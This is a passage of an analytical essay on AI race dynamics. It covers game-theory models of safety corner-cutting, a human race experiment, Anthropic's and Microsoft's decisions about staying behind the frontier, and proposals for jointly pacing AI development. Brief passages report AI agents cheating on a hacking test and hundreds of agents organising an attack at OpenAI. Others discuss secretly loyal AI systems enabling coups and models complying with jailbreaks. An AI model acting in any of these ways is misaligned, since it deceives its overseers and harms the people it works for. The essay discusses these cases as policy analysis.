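The number of teams matters mainly because it changes the gap at the top. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The average gap between the best two of n teams is then μ/(n + 1). With μ at 1, it is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. If the teams know each other's capabilities and μ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster is

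1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

Cutting all precautions can raise a team's score by at most 1, so skill decides the race when μ is large, but a reckless team can beat a much better one when μ is small.

What the teams know also matters. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut simply adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

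s = μ/(en)

so every team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take more risk. The next table applies the formulas for all three versions.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
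| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk. But adding teams can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

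In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In 2013 they thought real teams were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish benchmark scores with every release, so the version in which every team's capabilities are known to all is probably closer to reality, except for what leaders hide in unreleased models.

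*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that public information is usually less risky than private information, so it would be rash to conclude that developers should keep their progress secret. In its model, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically, but the first effect is usually stronger. The two models give different results on transparency, but in both, a close race is more dangerous.

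If nobody can change the gap, lowering the enmity has the same effect as widening it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a promise by every firm to donate a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race then hurts less, because the winner keeps less. If firms regard the donations as e_w times as bad as a disaster, the promise multiplies their enmity by

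(1 − τ)/(1 − τe_w)

If two firms with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 promise half the profits to causes they mostly like (e_w = 0.2), their effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 46 percent. This works only if the firms trust that a winner with enormous power would still pay.

The direction of an effect in these models is much more reliable than its size. In the first table, disaster is certain when rivals are tied, yet OpenAI and Anthropic, though competing closely, both slowed some of their training in 2026 after their own accidents. The models leave out that kind of learning during a race. They also assume that safety only slows a leader down. A real leader also gives up revenue when it holds back an AI system, so it might not use a wide lead to be more careful.

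### When a follower gambles

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the most capable team always wins, so the model can't represent a follower that overtakes by being reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study that case by modeling states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe.

If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so its progress can add to the shared risk. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is close behind, it is willing to cut corners on safety for a chance to get ahead. The shared risk then falls if the follower catches up, presumably because it no longer needs to take that risk.

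A follower can be most dangerous when it is just behind the leader, so helping it catch up could make everyone safer. Anyone considering such help would need to know how hostile the rivals are, because in a milder rivalry it could do harm. Stafford and colleagues also warn of risk compensation. When the rivals are not yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer also makes states more willing to use them, which can cancel or reverse the benefit.

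Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when a country would choose to pause. In their model, two countries each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Whether a country pauses depends on the gap between the two, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be, and how sure they are about what superintelligence requires.

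When two countries are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very harmful. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway. But if the follower worries more about losing than about a catastrophe, it may see the pause as its one chance to overtake, and race. When both countries fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. In a middle case, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

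A wide lead can make the leader careful and the follower reckless. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller and when countries are less certain about the path to superintelligence. When countries are confident about what it takes to win, the follower becomes desperate and the leader feels safe enough to race.

### An experiment with human players

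Little evidence exists on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants acted as companies competing for technological supremacy. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main regressions cover 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

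The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Losers faced no setback.

These rules made it very tempting to choose Unsafe when the players were level. In a nine-round game with a maximum setback risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, it would win with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units while its rival got 8.6. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 7.

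The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. They expected players facing a 90 percent maximum to choose Unsafe less often than players facing 60 percent, but both groups chose it about 56 percent of the time. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. After seeing that people did not behave as expected, the researchers added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

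The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. The strongest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In the fullest regression, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing it too (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The coefficient fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a separate model that allowed some pairs to be riskier overall than others.

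The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient on lead −0.296, p = 0.048). When Fernández Domingos and Han left out what the player had done in the first round, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

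Even that pattern holds only in some situations. Summing the coefficients in the fullest regression gives a different effect of being one step ahead for each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Previous round | Effect of one step of lead (coefficient) | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
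| Player chose Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. In simpler regressions that leave out the previous round's combination of moves, the coefficient on being ahead is also slightly positive, at 0.106 or 0.065. These results are hard to interpret partly because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so a lead is also a sign that a player prefers that move. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their coefficients are associations and don't isolate causes, but they state their conclusion much more confidently in their title.

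The setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt rivals and bystanders too. People risking a few pounds of their own may be more careful than a company risking other people's lives, or they may be less careful because so little is at stake. The experiment gives some reason to think that one developer's carelessness spreads to the next, but only weak support for the idea that followers are reckless because they are behind.

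In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in groups of two to five. The seven models had no common strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their payoffs, and presenting the same rules differently could change their choices. Their play is therefore weak evidence of how people or companies would act.

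### Whether trailing firms innovate more

Followers might also raise the overall risk by pushing the frontier forward. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that disk-drive makers trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. The effect was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, such as among firms that made drives for their own computers.

A likely reason is that a leader's new product takes sales from its old one, while a follower's takes sales from the leader. Igami estimated this effect using data on disk drives from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to move first and a large cost advantage over newcomers, yet they innovated later. Reluctance to take sales from their own products explained at least 51 percent of the delay.

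AI leaders don't seem to share that reluctance. Anthropic had released two successors to Claude Opus 4.5 before the first open-weight model matched it. AI also differs from disk drives in that a developer can use its newest model to build the next one, and rivals can use distillation. The disk-drive evidence is a good reason not to assume that followers are passive, but it concerns speed, and neither Lerner nor Igami studied how carefully the firms worked.

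### One developer far ahead, or a close field

In most of these models, loss of control is less likely when a developer who wants to be careful has a wide lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing diverts people and money from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. It also cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If one of those people is the leader, a wide lead only means that nobody else can stop them.

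For concentration of power, a wide lead is the problem. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AI that replaces those people removes that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

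- a head of state or a company's leadership builds AI systems that are openly loyal to them;
- someone hides a secret loyalty in systems that others then rely on;
- a few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

The third danger grows with the size of the lead. If another company has a model almost as good, its customers and its government can defend themselves, and the leader's staff can't assume that nobody will notice what they do. Close rivals help less with the other two dangers. An army could equip itself with AI loyal to one person even if five companies sold equally good models, and a hidden loyalty is dangerous wherever the system is in use. A rival's model might help inspectors find a hidden loyalty, but only if they are allowed to examine the system.

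Several developers close together in the race can also share an interest in avoiding rules, and each can misuse its own systems. Close competition between two companies may push them to skip tests even as it checks each other's power. A government that wants the checks without the skipped tests therefore can't rely on close competition alone. It could, for instance, give outsiders access to the leader's models and limit what any single executive can order those models to do.

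A moderate gap may be better than a very wide or very narrow one. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which a follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In this model, when the rewards of being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. Nobody has worked out what that means in months of AI progress. I would guess it means months rather than years, which would give a leader enough time to stop and investigate a worrying model but not enough to disarm everyone else.

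### The American lead over China

Amodei wants a wider gap between American and Chinese developers. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted at length in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed further, in Amodei's view, those projects would take the lead and run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

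Amodei expects the stakes to be this high because he thinks powerful AI would be like a country of 10 million Nobel Prize winners with expertise in every field, a comparison he made in an interview with ChinaTalk. According to Semafor, his January 2026 essay argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

In May 2026, Anthropic warned that a neck-and-neck race between the United States and China would erode safety standards. As evidence, it noted that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety evaluations, and that an updated DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques (The Decoder, 2026). Anthropic also described two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, Washington tightens export controls on chips and disrupts Chinese labs' distillation of American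 models, so the United States keeps its advantage in compute and democracies set the rules. Anthropic thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed in this scenario.

Those figures show that many Chinese developers took few precautions while they were months behind, but not that a narrower gap would make either side more careless. The warning depends on the second claim. Anthropic's commercial interest in restricting its rivals is a reason for caution about this warning too.

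Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining it. One country could lead in benchmark scores while another leads in cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in factories and hospitals. A lead matters when it gives one side a specific capability to use against the other, such as cyberattacks the other can't detect or recover from. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews, which a better model doesn't supply.

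This is a fair criticism of the word "lead", and the uneven capabilities of current models support it. It is weaker against Amodei's longer-term claim, because a country with millions of tireless expert engineers could also improve its factories and supply chains. A lead of a few months might end before those improvements were made, though.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obediently serve the state. I don't think this objection succeeds, because Amodei treats these as alternative outcomes. Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, or they might keep control and use it for domination. The same outcomes are possible if the leader in the race is American, but Amodei says less about an American company or government keeping control of its AI and abusing it.

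Bauschard's best objection is that a very large American lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a follower that is far behind doesn't gamble, but the only gamble available to it is with the technology itself, while a nuclear-armed state has other ways to gamble.

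A wider lead over China would also leave the gap between the top American developers unchanged. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on the gap between first and second place. The second-placed developer is usually American, so even if chip controls put Chinese labs a full year behind, Anthropic and OpenAI would still be close enough to fear losing to each other. The extra months would make the leader safer only if the American companies agreed to use them to be more careful instead of racing each other.

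## Companies that chose to stay behind the frontier

A company can try to stay a step behind its rivals so that it doesn't push them to rush. Some of Anthropic's supporters believed in 2022 that it would stay behind, and Microsoft said in April 2025 that it was doing so. Neither company is trying to stay behind now. Anthropic sells some of the strongest models in the world, and Microsoft is openly trying to catch up.

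### Claude before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Amodei decided to keep testing it internally, partly to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told Perrigo it was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

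Dario Amodei said in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that Anthropic had kept a product off the market for roughly six months. The company was unsure how safe the new technology was and whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. On a 2026 podcast quoted by NDTV, Amodei said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". If so, Anthropic's closest rivals already knew roughly what was possible before the product was released.

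Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude also did little to prepare anyone outside the industry, because the public didn't know there was anything to prepare for. Perrigo notes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years. By holding Claude back, Anthropic may have delayed both the race and regulators' awareness of those dangers.

### What Anthropic's supporters understood

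Anthropic never ruled out selling products. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a March 2022 interview by the Future of Life Institute, the sibling co-founders said they had made the company a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put a public mission ahead of profit. Daniela Amodei said that if shareholders wanted to sell a language model the company considered unsafe, and Anthropic wanted to do more research first, the law would largely protect Anthropic. Dario Amodei said the company might well deploy something, and that it was important to give investors and employees correct expectations "so no one is surprised by what you're doing".

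Anthropic's 2024 releases surprised some people who had expected it to stay behind the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early funder of Anthropic, had understood from Dario Amodei that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The writer Gwern described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 in the discussion under *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* (2024). As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to advance the frontier first.

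Holding back the release of its strongest model would let Anthropic reduce the pressure on rivals and keep the model away from criminals. It would not reduce the risk of losing control of the model inside the company, since Anthropic's staff would still be running it.

Nobody in the dispute produced a written promise. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the idea "definitely Anthropic's vibe around 2022" but not a hard public commitment. One Anthropic employee wrote in the Claude 3 discussion that the strategy had always seemed looser than that. By the employee's account, the company would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, but had not promised never to advance the state of the art.

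Critics also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". One critic argued that Amodei could not honestly have told investors this while telling Moskovitz that Anthropic would avoid any meaningful lead. Gwern saw no direct contradiction, because two companies could stay so far ahead that newcomers gave up, even if Anthropic always sold the second-best model. In that scenario, any newcomer that spent billions to challenge them would face a price cut or a better model that one of them had held in reserve. Other participants doubted that investors would put in billions on those terms.

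The most likely explanation is that Anthropic sincerely intended to stay behind the frontier but never made it a rule. Moskovitz and Gwern have similar recollections, and the first two public versions of Claude are consistent with this, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Gwern's conversation took place a month before ChatGPT came out. By August 2023, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" and that, once it had happened, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

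A month after that interview, Anthropic published its first safety framework. The employee in the Claude 3 discussion said the new strategy was to scale and release models only within the framework's limits. Those limits concerned the danger of Anthropic's own models, so the company could move ahead of its competitors as long as its safeguards kept up. Anthropic had in effect replaced an informal understanding about overall risk with a written policy about the risk from its own models. Several critics said they had read the framework at the time and hadn't noticed this change.

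### The dispute over Claude 3

The argument began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and described its largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Anthropic's main comparison mostly used the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A footnote acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. In a tally by the forum post's author, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores. GPT-4 Turbo had no score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which Opus probably led. In one user's test with 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3.

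Claude 3 therefore advanced the public frontier a little at most, although Perrigo wrote that it was by some measures the most capable system on sale. Some critics objected whether or not Opus was ahead, because Anthropic had either advertised it misleadingly or released the kind of frontier-advancing model its supporters thought it wouldn't.

*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, another 2024 forum post, addresses the separate question of whether the release made the world less safe. If OpenAI reacted by releasing its next model three months early, it would have to take that time from training, safety testing or product development. It could hardly cut training if it wanted to beat Claude 3, so safety testing would be at risk. OpenAI could also move people from safety to capability research, though their skills and motives differ, or give safety a smaller share of its future chips and hires.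 Rivals might also work out from Claude 3's abilities how Anthropic had achieved them, which, according to the post, could speed up the field by three months at worst. The post argues that all of these effects are unlikely or small because Claude 3 was barely ahead. These are informed guesses, most of which only OpenAI's staff could check.

Some defenders argued that a close competitor slows the race. A company with the only good version of a world-changing product can charge high prices, so investors would put a lot of money into it. If three companies have similar products, investors don't know which will win, competition lowers the expected profits, and each company gets only part of the money. Under Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, a lab with a third of the budget would work at about 58 percent of the speed.

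The weak point in this defence is the assumption that total funding stays the same. One critic in the Claude 3 discussion doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money. A defender conceded that most of Anthropic's money would otherwise have gone to other start-ups or to Google's internal work. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that spending on models was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, spending triples in less than six months, which is enough to offset a three-way split. Defenders may still be right that a monopolist would have raised even more, but competition doesn't appear to have left AI companies short of money since 2022.

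### Microsoft as "a very tight second"

Microsoft's reasons for staying behind the frontier were mainly commercial. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told CNBC that Microsoft would build models three to six months behind the leaders, an approach he called "off-frontier" (*Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, NBC San Diego, 2025). He said that waiting made it cheaper to build a model for a specific purpose, and that building the best model in the world first was "very, very expensive" and duplicated others' work.

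The strategy depended on OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and used its models in the Copilot assistant. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, Microsoft offered a similar feature within weeks. Microsoft's products therefore stayed close to the frontier even though the models it built itself were behind. Those models added little to overall risk. Microsoft's main contribution to risk was its investment, which helped OpenAI, the frontier leader, move faster.

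It is also doubtful that Microsoft chose this position freely. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI had barred the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence. Suleyman may partly have been presenting a restriction as a strategy in April, though the savings were also real. He had also called long-term self-sufficiency in AI "absolutely mission-critical", so Microsoft never meant to remain a follower permanently.

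After the two companies renegotiated the contract, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman, seven months after the "off-frontier" interview. Suleyman told Axios that the team wanted AI that stays subordinate to humans. He rejected talk of a race and expected the team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. He also said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and described its leaders as "accelerationists" who still wanted some constraints.

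By June 2026 Suleyman was telling Semafor that Microsoft had the resources to "make sure that we do catch up". Its new models were "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art a few months earlier. The old strategy would have put them in roughly the same position, but Microsoft now aimed to reach the frontier. It was designing its own chips and had told employees in some divisions to use Copilot instead of Anthropic's Claude Code, partly to save money and partly to improve its own product. Suleyman said Microsoft refused to distil other companies' models, which is one of the cheaper ways to follow the leaders.

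### Why neither company stayed behind

Anthropic and Microsoft both gave up following once they had a reason to lead and nothing left to stop them. Anthropic had no written rule against leading, and ChatGPT showed how much money and attention the first mover could win. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did restrict it, until the two companies changed the terms. By then, relying on OpenAI's models was a concern for Microsoft because the two were becoming rivals. Microsoft had listed OpenAI as a competitor since July 2024, and OpenAI had begun to buy computing capacity elsewhere.

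Microsoft also faced pressure from investors. Semafor reported in June 2026 that its shares had fallen 16 percent since the start of the year, partly because investors feared that competitors were taking business from it. Anthropic was less able to wait because it had no income from products like Windows and Office. According to Perrigo, Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and Amodei expected the frontier models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion each. Anthropic could get that much from customers, from big technology companies that might demand concessions, or perhaps from a government.

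Following isn't always bad business. Spending on Opus 4.8 in July 2026 showed that many buyers are content with something cheaper than the best model. But the company that made Opus 4.8 also had the best model. A developer that deliberately stays six months behind now competes with open-weight models of similar quality that are free to download, which probably makes a closed follower's position harder to hold than it was in 2022.

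Two cases are too few for a general rule. Both companies also had the talent and backing to lead, whereas most followers are behind because they can't do better. Still, outsiders should not rely on a company to stay behind voluntarily when it could lead. Critics of Claude 3 could not agree on what Anthropic had promised, so a promise of this kind would be hard to enforce.

### How a race to the top is supposed to work

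Anthropic's main argument for leading is that it can pull other companies towards safer practices. Amodei says a race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Amodei compares the pressure from recruits, customers and sometimes the media to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to coordinate it.

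An early example is interpretability, the study of how models work internally and why they behave as they do. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that Anthropic used to advertise this research to job candidates, and that other organisations "sooner or later" began working on it, whether or not they had prioritised it before. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic published all of its interpretability research, although the work had no commercial value for about four years.

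Amodei admitted in the same podcast that cybersecurity is harder to spread this way, because a company has to do much of it quietly. The same is probably true of monitoring the agents that a lab runs internally. Job candidates and customers couldn't see how OpenAI watched its test environments before the attack on Hugging Face, so they couldn't reward a competitor for doing it better. Market pressure does less to spread practices that outsiders can't see, including some of the most important ones.

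Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the recruiting effect "a cool dynamic" but suspects it can be self-reinforcing. Mowshowitz points out that candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there, so they may say they chose it for some safety practice even if they don't care about it. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the results are usually good. However, a company that discovered this overestimate might drop the practice.

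### Whether rivals copied Anthropic's safety framework

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case. OpenAI followed within a few months of Anthropic's first framework, but the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon date from February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic's. Amodei overstated the pace when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months.

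Others also helped spread safety frameworks. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* suggests that the evaluation group now called METR came up with the idea and may have influenced OpenAI directly. Governments also pushed for frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Anthropic almost certainly sped up their spread by showing that a company could publish one and still compete, but nobody can say how many would exist without Anthropic.

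A company can copy another's framework without copying its behaviour. At least six of the frameworks cite rivals' actions as a possible reason to relax requirements or discount a risk. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Perrigo in 2024 that such voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments had to build rules around them. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause supports this concern.

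The two clearest examples of Anthropic's influence come from a time when it was a follower, which counts against the claim that a company has to lead to be influential. Anthropic was still behind GPT-4 when it published its framework, and it had been using interpretability to compete for recruits before then. It was a close follower, though, and *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* attributes its role as a trendsetter to being near the frontier. A company with models two years out of date might have had much less influence.

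### Pulling harder and moving faster

Amodei acknowledged in November 2026 that there is "a real tension here", because a leading company pulls others up "with more force" but also speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy as a whole, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races and draws others into both, so they copy its safety practices but also race towards superintelligence. This might be worthwhile if the best safety practices were good enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". He sees even less reason to accept the extra speed because Amodei admits that a company can race to the top from second place or from a tie for first.

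Gan's model of safety research gives a rough idea of the exchange rate. In that model, a year of research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at any given level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. If a leader's presence brings dangerous models forward by m months, and everyone loses that much research time, the leader has to reduce the danger by at least a share of

x = 1 − e^(−1.03m/12)

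just to break even.

| Dangerous models arrive earlier by | Reduction in danger needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% |
| 3 months | 23% |
| 6 months | 40% |
| 12 months | 64% |

A leader's achievements should be compared with what the same company could achieve as a close follower, so only the extra influence from leading counts. In the worst case that *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* considered, leaked ideas speed up the field by three months. To offset that, a leader would have to make everyone's models almost a quarter less dangerous than it could have made them from second place. Better frameworks alone seem unlikely to do that, but a method that reliably kept models under control might, if everyone adopted it. The figures probably overstate the harm of early acceleration, because a month of research in 2023 was probably worth less than one is now. They also rest on the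 assumption that no other company would have taken the leader's place. With several American companies close together, any one of them may speed up the field only a little.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

The other argument for leading, which Amodei made on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that researchers can't make powerful models safe without powerful models to study. In 2018, he and colleagues at OpenAI wrote about debate, a technique in which two models argue and a human judges which is right. They didn't need a strong model to think of the method, but they needed one to test it, because weak models couldn't argue coherently enough for a human to judge them. In Amodei's experience, trying a method reveals problems and ideas that nobody had thought of.

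Powerful models proved useful even in interpretability, where researchers had made a lot of progress with small ones. By 2023 OpenAI was using a very powerful model to help explain the parts of a weaker one, and Anthropic had also found this useful. Amodei described scaling and safety as two snakes coiled around each other. He thought a company that couldn't afford to build frontier models could still do some useful research, but probably not much and not fast enough.

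These examples show that some research needs a capable model, but not necessarily the most capable one in the world. If debate works only above a certain level of ability, a follower can start studying it a few months after the leader, when its own models reach that level. By 2026 even open-weight models were much more capable than Anthropic's 2023 models, and Kimi K3 cheated on a hacking test much as OpenAI's agents did. Outside researchers can download such a model and study its internals without racing anyone. Most of the failures that Amodei now considers worth studying, such as deception and cheating, should be visible in six-month-old models.

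Leaders have an advantage with new kinds of failure. Hundreds of agents organised an attack at OpenAI in July 2026, and no follower could have studied that behaviour in its own models beforehand. If the first such failure among more capable models does permanent damage, research that starts six months later will be too late to prevent it. Outside safety researchers could see new failures early, without building a competing model, if they worked with the leader's unreleased models. But the leader would have to grant access, and Anthropic's founders chose not to depend on anyone else.

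Under the policy Gwern remembered, Anthropic would study frontier models privately and sell weaker ones, to get the research benefits of leading without the race. It did something like this for a few months in 2022, when a small company could still afford to train one of the best models without selling it. Researchers who want the newest model now need a company that can pay for it, and that company needs customers. Most customers have no interest in paying for research on a model they can't use.

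## Joint limits on leaders and the followers outside them

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. If all the leaders accept the same limit, none of them loses its place to another. They also gain time if every American developer takes part, because the nearest outsiders are then in China and further behind. The leaders have to trust each other for this to work. Because followers outside the limit keep catching up, the leaders also have to use the time well or bring those followers in before it runs out.

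### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing AI down in three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that somebody can check whether it keeps its promises. Some banking supervisors already work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
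3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

These steps do not amount to a halt, which Amodei still considered "both infeasible and undesirable" in November. By then the steps had become an outline for legislation, with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

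Part of the urgency comes from AI's growing role in building its successors. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the assessment, which had several plausible readings. If the finding is right, a limit that halved Anthropic's speed would only return it to its 2025 pace.

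Other leaders soon backed the idea. Fudenberg and Koh name Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. They also cite a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the companies are already free to slow down. Each company can do so on its own, but Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

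Other critics fear that Amodei's plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that it endangers both ways to win the AI race: reaching superintelligence first, or owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. A rule that every model must have an owner able to withdraw it would stop American companies from publishing weights, while Chinese companies could continue. People downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, three billion times in six months.

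Leavy's point about open weights is a strong objection to a rule that covers every model, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers only frontier models, because open-weight models trail the frontier by months. The worry about superintelligence depends on how much the leaders slow down compared with their lead.

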